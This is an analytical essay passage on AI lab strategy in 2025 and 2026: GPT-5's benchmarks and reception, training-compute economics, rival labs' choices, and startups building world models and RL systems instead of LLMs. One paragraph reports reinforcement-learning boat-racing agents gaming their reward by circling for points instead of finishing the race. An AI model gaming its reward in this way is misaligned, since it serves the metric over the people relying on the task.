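| AIME 2025 | competition maths, without tools | 94.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | faults in real software | 74.9% |
| Aider Polyglot | code editing in several languages | 88% |
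| MMMU | questions that combine images and text | 84.2% |
| GPQA | advanced science (the slower GPT-5 pro) | 88.4% |
| HealthBench Hard | difficult medical conversations | 46.2% |

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it solved about 357. Its score on the full set would have been between about 71%, if it had failed the other 23, and about 76%, if it had solved them all. Two days earlier Anthropic had reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1, so these figures cannot show which model was better.

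The largest gains OpenAI claimed for GPT-5 over o3 were in reliability and efficiency. With web search on, answers from GPT-5's reasoning version were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. When OpenAI removed the images from a test about charts, o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also outperformed o3 while writing 50 to 80% fewer tokens.

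GPT-5 looked weaker in outside tests. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's benchmark, it scored 65.7% and xAI's Grok 4 scored 66.7%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 scored 9.9% and Grok 4 scored 16%. Futurism also cites a benchmark run by the researcher Sayash Kapoor and his team, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was more accurate than GPT-5 but cost $400 to run, compared with $30 for GPT-5.

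### Why it disappointed people

GPT-5 "landed with a thud", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Altman had promised even free users PhD-level intelligence, but within days they were posting GPT-5's mistakes in simple maths and geography. He said the router had been down for part of a day, so hard questions went to the fast model. Axios noted that the fast model was much less of an advance than the reasoning model, and that coding, where GPT-5 was strongest, did not produce examples that spread on social media.

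Some complaints had little to do with ability. During the launch broadcast, OpenAI showed a bar chart in which a lower score had a taller bar, according to City AM's *ChatGPT-5 launch took the shine off OpenAI*. OpenAI had also replaced GPT-4o and four other models in ChatGPT without warning, and many users wanted them back. Some users of Anthropic's models were similarly attached. *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, in the newsletter Platformer, describes a funeral that about 200 people held in San Francisco that month for Anthropic's retired Claude 3 models.

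Marcus drew a much larger conclusion, writing that nobody with intellectual integrity could still believe that "pure scaling will get us to AGI". Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, replied to such criticism that "our scaling laws still hold" and that he saw no sign of diminishing returns on pretraining. Both men were using GPT-5 to argue about pretraining, a stage that OpenAI had probably cut back for that model.

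### The distance from GPT-4

Altman had invited people to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4, and Epoch AI did so. One of its measures was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times as long as GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times as long as GPT-4's. The second gap between releases was shorter, so the pace hardly changed:

GPT-3 to GPT-4: 33.5 months / log₂(36) = 33.5 / 5.17 ≈ 6.5 months per doubling

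GPT-4 to GPT-5: 28.8 months / log₂(25) = 28.8 / 4.64 ≈ 6.2 months per doubling

Older benchmarks gave a different impression because models were already scoring near the maximum. A New Scientist journalist wrote that GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 were smaller on many benchmarks than GPT-4's gains over GPT-3. When Obsolete asked him for examples for its article *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, he named MMLU and the coding test HumanEval. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points, but GPT-5 eliminated 80% of GPT-4's failures, while GPT-4 eliminated 67% of GPT-3's.

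These comparisons rebut the claim that progress had stalled since 2023. They do not show that GPT-5 was a large advance on o3, which was less than four months old and was the relevant comparison for most critics. Epoch AI also calls its own method naive, because for each period it chose the well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled. Wildeford's judgment that GPT-5 was an incremental step and on trend seems about right. Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress* attributes the impression of slow progress to frequent releases that each improve a little on the last.

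Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dates the change to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not release o1-preview until September 2024, so either the date is imprecise or something else also contributed.

### A smaller training run than GPT-4.5's

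GPT-5 probably broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute between GPT generations. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had to infer this because OpenAI has not published either model's training compute, but it thinks the conclusion is very likely correct.

The explanation starts from the old division of spending, in which pretraining took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. The methods behind reasoning models made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining by roughly a factor of ten and still get the same performance:

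| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| With reasoning techniques | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

The saving is a factor of 202 / 22, or about 9.2. Epoch AI offers these amounts as an illustration. It believes GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than Grok 4's roughly $500 million, and that the factor of ten is rough and varies with the benchmark. The calculation also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably cost more in total.

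Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself because it lacked the time, training data and computing power for the necessary experiments, which cost more on a large model. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, particularly Anthropic, whose models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

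The saving could not last because, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from the second row of the table, with pretraining held at $20 million, post-training would rise to $20 million after four months, for a total of $40 million, and to $200 million after eight, for a total of $220 million. The second total is more than the old method cost, and by then cutting pretraining again would save little. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, unless good data or RL tasks ran short.

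If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI did not attempt a larger pretraining run for GPT-5, the model's reception supports the view McGrew had expressed after GPT-4.5, that in 2025 the next dollar was better spent on reasoning. The reception cannot show whether larger pretraining runs still work, as Lightcap claimed, or have stopped working.

Other companies were making similar trade-offs. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. So a rival that read in September about GPT-5's small training run learned little about a method it already used.

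GPT-5's reception certainly could not have influenced anything that rivals had done earlier in the year:

| Company | Decision | Date in 2025 | Days from GPT-5's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code | 24 February | 164 before |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 5 April | 124 before |
| Meta | Meta Superintelligence Labs | 30 June | 38 before |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July | 29 before |
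| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 103 after |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December | 116 after |

### Google puts its faith in pretraining

Gemini 3 Pro led the main rankings as soon as it was released. It scored 91.9% on GPQA's hardest set of science questions and 37.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, according to The Decoder. The testing company Artificial Analysis said Google had "the most intelligent model" for the first time, VentureBeat reported.

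Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited Gemini 3's improvement to better pretraining and better post-training in a post on X at the launch. He described the jump in pretraining since Gemini 2.5 as being as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight". His point about post-training received less attention. The Information's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* attributed the model's quality specifically to pretraining, an area in which OpenAI had recently struggled. Google published neither the loss nor the training compute, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each stage contributed.

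Google had described this strategy publicly before GPT-5 was released. In *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025) quotes Hassabis as saying in May that a lab should scale known techniques "to the maximum" and work on new ideas at the same time. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin guessed that better algorithms would matter more than additional computing power.

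In December, after GPT-5's poor reception and Gemini 3's good one, Hassabis gave almost the same answer. The Hans India's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* quotes him as saying that scaled-up versions of current systems would at minimum be a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety". Axios's *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports that he still guessed AGI would also need one or two breakthroughs on the level of the transformer.

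Hassabis set out his disagreement with LeCun most clearly in January 2026. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) asked him what got the industry past its worries about a slowdown. Hassabis said that Google had never shared those worries and that pretraining, post-training and longer thinking could still be improved. He named continual learning, better memory and long-term planning as likely gaps. But he was sure that large foundation models would be part of AGI, and the only question for him was whether they would be "a key component or the only component".

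Google may have had some doubts about scaling in 2024, when three people told Bloomberg that an upcoming Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. But Hassabis's public position barely changed between May 2025 and January 2026, so GPT-5 probably did not change his mind. By May 2026 he thought AGI could be four years away or less, which he told Axios reflected growing confidence in the industry's technical approach (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026).

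Google's decision most resembles the third lesson, to do pretraining better than OpenAI did. Google also had good reasons of its own, since it designs its own AI chips, had a search business to protect, and had already topped most rankings that spring with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3's model card lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, a month before GPT-4.5 came out. Google may therefore have begun preparing the training data before either OpenAI disappointment became public, but this is an inference from timing, because a company can start training long after its data cutoff.

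The clearest evidence of one lab learning from another in 2025 is of OpenAI learning from Google. In an internal memo, Altman warned his staff of "rough vibes" and "temporary economic headwinds". eWeek's *OpenAI Braces for Turbulence as Google Surges* quotes him as writing that Google had done "excellent work recently in every aspect", including pretraining. The Rundown's *OpenAI braces for "rough vibes"* adds that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining while scaling GPT-5, and that Altman wanted to focus on ambitious bets such as synthetic data and automated AI research. The Rundown dates the memo to October, before Gemini 3's release, but Goldman's (2025) *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* dates it to late November.

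On 1 December Altman declared a "Code Red", under which OpenAI would move resources to ChatGPT and delay other projects, including advertising. The company also planned to release a new reasoning model the following week. Goldman reports that ChatGPT still had 800 million weekly users, against 650 million monthly users for Gemini. The alarm was therefore about where the competition was heading.

Critics could fairly object that a better LLM is still an LLM. TechRadar's *AGI is a pipe dream until we solve one big problem* (2025) made this argument about Gemini 3 after that year's NeurIPS conference. It also claimed that researchers there agreed scaling was no longer worthwhile, but it named none of them. Gemini 3's success is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining had already stopped producing useful gains, though it does not show that scaling leads to AGI.

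### Anthropic and coding

Anthropic's main choice of 2025 was to put less effort into competition problems in maths and computer science and more into the work businesses give to LLMs. It announced this on 24 February, three days before GPT-4.5 came out, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same day, it introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run a programmer's files. Claude Opus 4 followed in May, and Anthropic advertised it as the best coding model in the world.

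In his January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending so little on RL that raising the amount from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected companies to raise it to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and he presented this as an addition to scaling pretraining. Epoch AI later used much the same economic argument to explain GPT-5.

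He did tell Kantrowitz in July, a week before GPT-5's release, that there was perhaps a 20 to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years, because of a shortage of data or computing power or for some reason nobody understood. But he had already expressed some uncertainty in 2024, so GPT-4.5 need not have prompted this doubt.

Anthropic's focus on coding fits the second lesson, to keep LLMs and scale something other than pretraining. But customer demand explains that focus at least as well as any OpenAI setback does. Anthropic said its annualised revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by August, including more than $500 million from Claude Code. Coding also suits RL because its results are easy to check. If Epoch AI is right about the pressures on OpenAI, Anthropic's lead in coding had more influence on GPT-5 than GPT-5 had on Anthropic.

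### Meta's Behemoth

Meta is the rival lab most likely to have lost faith in scaling, because its own largest model went wrong. On 5 April it released two Llama 4 models and previewed a third, Behemoth, which had nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for each token. Meta had used Behemoth to help train the smaller models, and claimed that the unfinished model beat GPT-4.5 on several maths and science tests.

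The smaller models disappointed developers. Meta had also advertised a high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, but the ranking was for a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth until the autumn or later because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Epoch AI counts Behemoth among the models that used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the best models from other companies.

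Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by buying talent and computing power. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. On 30 June Zuckerberg put Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He said he did so because superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, was coming into sight. He told staff that Meta would keep developing Llama 4 and begin research on a new generation of models to reach the frontier within about a year. Two weeks later he promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

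Most of the researchers he named in the June announcement came from OpenAI. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, became the unit's chief scientist in July, and OpenAI still listed him among GPT-5's contributors when it launched the model in August. The company probably would not have paid so much for the people who knew OpenAI's method best if it thought that method was a dead end.

The third lesson fits Meta's decisions best. Zuckerberg seems to have blamed Meta's execution for Llama 4's failure and kept the general method. That failure was Meta's own and was public by May, so it can explain the new unit without OpenAI's troubles. GPT-4.5's reception in February might have made Behemoth's problems look less like Meta's fault alone, but no public statement by Zuckerberg supports this. LeCun, who thought LLMs were the wrong path, left at the end of the year to found his own company.

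### xAI's equal split

With Grok 4, released on 9 July, xAI took the move towards RL further than any other company had publicly admitted to. Besides the equal split between RL and pretraining that Ord noted, xAI said that it had used about ten times as much RL compute as for Grok 3's reasoning version. If pretraining was the same for both and counts as 1 unit, the total rose from

1 + 0.1 = 1.1

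to

1 + 1 = 2,

an increase of 82%.

The company's stated reason was that, while working on Grok 3's reasoning, its researchers had seen trends suggesting that they could scale RL much further. They had also collected checkable problems from subjects beyond maths and coding. This is the clearest example of the second lesson, which o1's success had encouraged more than GPT-4.5's failure had. The other obvious explanation is that xAI had more chips than most competitors. It trained Grok 4 on Colossus, its cluster of about 200,000 graphics processors in Memphis, and RL could use them without requiring more good text. A year later xAI was renting computing power to Google and Anthropic, and in TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) LeCun called this the only way for Musk to recover the cost.

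Equal spending on RL did not give xAI a lasting overall lead. Grok 4 stayed ahead of GPT-5 on both versions of Chollet's puzzles, but GPT-5 took first place on Artificial Analysis's combined index a month after Grok 4's release. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run was also cheaper than Grok 4's. Musk still planned to build bigger base models. In November he said that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters, twice as many as the model behind Grok 3 and Grok 4.

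### DeepSeek and the shortage of chips

US export controls gave DeepSeek a reason to use less compute that was unrelated to theories of intelligence. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo and had never been money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules.

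Only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters work on any one token, so the arithmetic for its 14.8 trillion training tokens is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

If V3 had used every parameter for every token, its training would have taken about 6.0 × 10^25 floating-point operations, 18 times as many as it did. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million, excluding research and earlier experiments. It released V3 in December 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

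In September 2025 DeepSeek continued in the same direction with a version of V3 that compares each token with at most 2,048 earlier tokens instead of all of them. A small component that needs little compute selects those tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token document, this reduces the work in the main comparison by a factor of about 62. DeepSeek said the purpose was efficiency on long texts, and it cut its prices by more than half.

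DeepSeek also spent more on RL. In the technical report for V3.2, published on 1 December, its researchers put their post-training budget at over 10% of the cost of pretraining, compared with Khatri's estimate of 3.75% for R1-Zero. That fits the second lesson, and so does their earlier work, which started before o1. The researchers also reported that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models. They attributed this to using less training compute and planned to close the gap by scaling up pretraining.

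## Companies founded to build something other than language models (2024 to 2026)

DeepSeek, Google and the other large rivals responded to the events of 2025 by building more language models. A few well-known researchers instead founded companies to build something else. LeCun started AMI Labs, Silver started Ineffable Intelligence, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started World Labs, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. If OpenAI's technical setbacks persuaded anyone to abandon LLMs, these four are the most likely candidates.

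### AMI Labs and the prediction of encodings

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, a few months after Zuckerberg reorganised the company's AI work. He had been Meta's chief AI scientist for about 12 years. His new Paris-based company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build world models, according to AsiaOne's *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026). Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion.

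His method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. A model that generates video has to predict every pixel, including unpredictable details such as the position of each leaf on a windy day. JEPA instead turns the video into an encoding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and predicts the encoding. The encoding can omit the leaves and keep the path of a moving ball.

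The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues built while he was still at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe its training, which repeats five steps:

1. A program cuts a video clip into blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into encodings.
3. A second network, the predictor, receives these encodings and markers showing where the hidden blocks were. It predicts the encodings of the hidden blocks.
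4. A copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct encodings.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

If x is the visible part of the clip, y the complete clip and m the markers, and if E is the encoder, E′ its copy and P the predictor, then

error = | P(m, E(x)) − E′(y) |

The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences, and only the hidden blocks count.

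A network with this design can reach zero error without learning anything. If the encoder gave every video the same encoding, say a row of zeros, the predictor could always output zeros and be correct. Researchers call this collapse. LLMs don't have this problem because the text fixes the correct next token and the model cannot change it.

To make collapse unlikely, V-JEPA 2 never adjusts the copy of the encoder to reduce the error. Instead, the copy's parameters are a moving average of the encoder's past parameters, so they follow the encoder slowly. If the copy moved 0.1% of the way towards the encoder at each step, a rate chosen here for illustration, it would need about 700 steps to close half of a fixed gap. The encoder therefore cannot make its task easier by quickly pushing the answers towards zero. Collapse is still possible, because a constant encoding would give an error of zero.

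Assran and colleagues also found that scaling helped. They started from a model that averaged 84.2% on six tests of recognising actions and objects:

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 22 million training videos instead of 2 million | 1.0 |
| 1 billion parameters instead of 300 million | 1.5 |
| 252,000 training steps instead of 90,000 | 0.8 |
| Sharper and longer clips | 0.7 |

The final score was 88.2%. LeCun's alternative to LLMs thus also improves with more data, parameters and training. His company is betting against LLMs specifically, so a rival could agree with him and still want just as many chips.

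### From watching to acting

A model trained only on videos cannot predict what a robot's movements will do. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. This predictor takes the current encoding, the arm's position and a proposed action, and predicts the encoding of the next frame.

To use it, a person gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The system encodes the picture, considers many possible actions, predicts the encoding that each would lead to, and chooses the one closest to the goal. Real encodings are very long, but suppose that they had only two numbers and that the goal was (2, 5):

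| Action | Predicted encoding | Distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Move left | (0, 4) | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Move right | (2, 4) | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Lift | (1, 7) | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The arm moves right, the camera takes a new picture, and the search starts again.

Robot arms in two laboratories used this method to pick up and place objects that the model had never seen. The researchers had collected no data from those robots and had not trained or rewarded the model for the tasks. That is impressive for so little robot data. But people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals, so they did much of the long-range planning themselves. According to Transformer, planning with world models still works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

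The robot's predictor is also autoregressive. It predicts each frame's encoding from the previous ones, so its errors can accumulate in the way LeCun considers fatal for LLMs. The robot looks again after it acts and corrects the prediction before the errors grow. An LLM agent does something similar when it runs its code and reads the error message.

The same encoder also worked well when the researchers connected it to a language model. The combination scored 84.0 on PerceptionTest, a set of questions about videos, and set records for models with about 8 billion parameters on several such tests. JEPA may therefore end up as a better vision component inside language models. That would vindicate LeCun's research without confirming his claim that LLMs are a dead end.

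AMI Labs has not yet shown results on this scale under its own name. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was still researching and building and gave no product plans or timetable, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

LeCun again called LLMs a dead end at a conference in July 2026 (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and said he had completed it with Claude. LeCun replied that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours, and that robots came nowhere near an eight-year-old's abilities (quoted in NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

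LeCun's examples are about physical skill and learning speed, not intellectual tasks. A system could prove theorems and draft contracts without being able to pick up a cup. His examples count against LLMs as a route to AGI only if intellectual work depends on the kind of understanding that robots lack. He believes it does, and AMI Labs hopes that world models will eventually predict causes and effects in abstract matters too, such as how to enter a new market. V-JEPA 2 has not been used to test this, and its robot tasks involved only objects on a table.

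### Ineffable Intelligence and learning without people

Silver raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in April 2026, according to Transformer. He wants superintelligence to emerge from RL alone, in systems that learn by experience and play without imitating human data. His best evidence is AlphaZero, the program his team at DeepMind built in 2017.

AlphaZero started with the rules of a game and a randomly initialized network. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win. A search then used the rules to explore possible continuations, which usually produced a better move than the network's first estimate. AlphaZero played whole games against itself, and training adjusted the network towards the moves the search had chosen and the actual results. As the network improved, the search improved too, which gave the network better moves to learn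 from. The same algorithm mastered several games and beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without training on human games.

Games suit this method in three ways that most work does not. The rules let the program calculate exactly what each move does, so it can practise millions of times without acting in the real world. Each game ends with a clear result. The program always has an opponent of equal strength, because it plays itself.

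A model learns nothing through RL from tasks it always fails. Self-play avoids this by giving a player an equal opponent, so that it wins about half of its decisive games however weak or strong it is. Most other tasks have no built-in way to match the difficulty to a beginner's ability. A network choosing at random among 26 letters and a space would type a particular ten-character phrase about once in 206 trillion attempts, and a useful legal contract is much longer. LLM developers solve this problem by pretraining on human text, which Silver wants to avoid. He could start with much easier tasks and gradually make them harder, but someone would have to design the tasks and decide what counts as success.

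Choosing what to reward is difficult. In an early OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning agents steered boats in a racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agents drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The same kind of mistake could be deadly in a hospital. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told Transformer that pretrained LLMs may be safer in this respect, because they absorb something close to ordinary human values from the text they learn from.

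Learning from experience isn't necessarily efficient either. Waymo's self-driving system has covered over 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation. A learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's real driving alone is about 133,000 times that. A good world model could reduce trial and error by letting an agent rehearse its actions first, so Silver may need something like what LeCun is trying to build.

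Silver wrote that generative language, video and code would "succeed in my absence" and were "in good hands". He did not justify his company by saying that LLMs had failed. This suggests he left because he wanted to work on reinforcement learning, though he still thinks experience can take AI further than imitation can.

### World Labs and the sale to AMD

World Labs also builds world models, but uses the term differently. Li calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", and AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March 2026 that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

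The company's first product, Marble, turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*, the scene is persistent and users can download it. A chair in the scene stays in place when the viewer looks away and back, whereas in a video that a model generates frame by frame as the viewer moves, the chair may change because the model has to draw it again.

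World Labs uses the frame-by-frame approach in one of its models but acknowledges its weaknesses, writing that such models show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city may look perfect from the air but turn out to be incoherent when someone tries to drive through it. A persistent scene solves only part of the problem, because it can record where a chair stands without predicting what happens when someone sits on it. Li's own definition of a world model includes how objects respond to force. Marble's main uses so far are in games, visual effects and robot simulation. Marble also generates scenes in full visual detail, and LeCun thinks predicting such detail wastes effort, so the two most famous world-model companies disagree about the method.

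The chipmaker AMD announced on 28 September 2026 that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in AMD shares. The deal closed on 13 November, according to ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026), and Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026) confirms that Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist. The shares were worth about $8 billion at closing, according to a calculation cited in Infobae's *AMD cerró la compra de World Labs, la startup de Fei-Fei Li* (2026). That is more than six times the $1.23 billion World Labs had raised from investors.

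The price shows that AMD values world models, but its reasons have little to do with whether LLMs lead to AGI. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said that designing chips for the next generation of AI requires understanding how models are changing (quoted in IT-Online's *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute* (2026)). Nvidia, AMD's main competitor, already had its own world models, Cosmos. AMD also profits if LLMs keep growing, because its customers include OpenAI and Meta (The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs*).

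Li said that she and her colleagues built World Labs on the belief that language alone "isn't sufficient for model development" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li*). This is one of the weaker claims against LLMs, and the leading developers partly accept it, since they train their models on images as well as text.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence is the hardest of the four companies to assess. The publication Transformer reports that at least one startup seeking an alternative is keeping its work secret. It does not name the startup, but the description fits Safe Superintelligence.

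He argues publicly from the field's history. In the November 2025 interview, he dated the age of scaling to 2020 to 2025, called the eight years before it an age of research, and said that the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He meant that everyone can now buy scale, so new ideas will make the difference. He did not say that these ideas must replace LLMs, and he still plans to use big computers.

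The dates are too neat, because research never stopped during the age of scaling. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put the growth of compute in the largest training runs at about 4 times a year over the past decade. They estimate that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result by about 3 times a year. If both rates held from 2020 to 2025, then

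more compute: 4^5 = 1,024 times, or 10 doublings

better algorithms: 3^5 = 243 times, or about 8 doublings

So research contributed nearly as much as scaling, even in the years that Sutskever assigns to scaling. The researchers warn that their estimates are uncertain. Sutskever could reply that by research he means big ideas, and the researchers agree that most of the gains came from many small improvements rather than breakthroughs like the transformer. But a steady supply of small improvements is a reason to doubt that the old approach has stopped producing progress.

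### Adding symbols to language models

A smaller group wants to combine LLMs with symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit concepts and logical rules. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 for Unreasonable Labs, which works on such neurosymbolic systems. He compares an LLM to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has some holes, and he thinks truly new ideas slip through them. He proposes a structured map of concepts that the system can revise after training, when an LLM's parameters no longer change.

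The evidence so far is thin. Unreasonable Labs says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet by borrowing the layered structure of a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, although they admit they are not experts. Scientists had also been publishing papers on lattices inspired by butterfly wings for decades, so neither system needed a new idea. In any case, Cao's approach keeps the language model and adds to it.

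### When the founders made up their minds

The first reports of trouble with Orion came out in November 2024. Most of the founders had committed themselves to another approach before then:

| Founder | Earliest clear commitment | Compared with the Orion reports |
|---|---|---|
| Silver | AlphaZero, 2017 | about 7 years before |
| LeCun | JEPA paper, 2022 | about 2 years before |
| Li | Launch of World Labs, September 2024 | 2 months before |
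| Sutskever | Statement that pretraining had plateaued, November 2024 | same month |

OpenAI's setbacks may have strengthened the convictions of Silver, LeCun and Li, but they cannot have been the source of those convictions. LeCun and Silver started their companies only after GPT-5 came out, but Meta's reorganisation more directly explains the timing of LeCun's departure.

Sutskever is the exception because he had worked at OpenAI. Orion had been in development for about 18 months by December 2024, so it would have begun in mid-2023, while he was still there, and he may have seen its early stages. If any of the four learned about the limits of pretraining from OpenAI, it was probably Sutskever, but he has not said publicly that Orion changed his mind.

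Other people left LLMs because the field had succeeded and no longer interested them. Louis Castricato studied LLMs for eight years before he quit his doctorate to found Overworld, which generates video-game worlds. He told the Associated Press that fundamental research on LLMs was over and that "now it's just applications". Someone who saw only a list of departures would mistakenly think he left because scaling had disappointed him.

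The investors may have learned more from OpenAI than the founders did. World Labs raised $230 million in 2024 and $1 billion in February 2026, and AMI Labs and Ineffable raised large rounds within about two months of that. These later rounds all came after GPT-5's poor reception, but they also came after three years in which LLMs had made AI companies enormously valuable, which gave investors both the money and the willingness to take risks. AMD and Nvidia, which both invested in World Labs, sell chips to AI developers of every kind, so their investments are little evidence of which approach they expect to win.

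### What the large labs pay for themselves

The biggest LLM developers are also investing in alternatives. Google DeepMind said at the start of 2025 that it would build "massive generative models that simulate the world". Its Genie 3 turns a written description into a realistic environment that people or AI agents can explore. It generates the scene frame by frame as they move, so it has the weakness that World Labs described. The worlds last only a few minutes, and agents can do little in them besides walk and jump. A better version could give RL agents unlimited environments to train in. Meta later hired Tim Brooks, who had led DeepMind's work on simulating the world, and Microsoft has begun building models that generate video-game environments.

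Google works on Genie 3 while it scales LLMs because Hassabis estimates a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. The other possibility, he said in the same interview, is that existing techniques can scale up to AGI "with some innovation". At those odds, dropping either kind of research would be reckless. He also expects any missing ideas to join large foundation models, not replace them, so the work on Genie 3 does not mean that Google has concluded language models were a mistake.

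*From AGI to ASI* reflects the same hedging, although it asks what happens after AGI. It uses ASI, or artificial superintelligence, for a system more capable than large organisations of people. Genewein and colleagues, who include DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, describe four routes from AGI to ASI:

- scaling up AGI systems;
- a change of paradigm, meaning a new kind of AI;
- large groups of AI agents working together;
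- AI that improves itself.

They say these could happen at the same time. They also think the current paradigm could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, or could just as well reach its limits by then. They hold this open view even though their company is spending heavily on one of those outcomes.

OpenAI's most visible investment in new designs was hiring Noam Shazeer from Google in June 2026. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI and returned in 2024 as part of a deal worth $2.7 billion, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. He then helped lead Gemini. The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies* (2026) quotes his 18 June announcement, in which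 his only stated reason for the move is that he wants to work with OpenAI's team.

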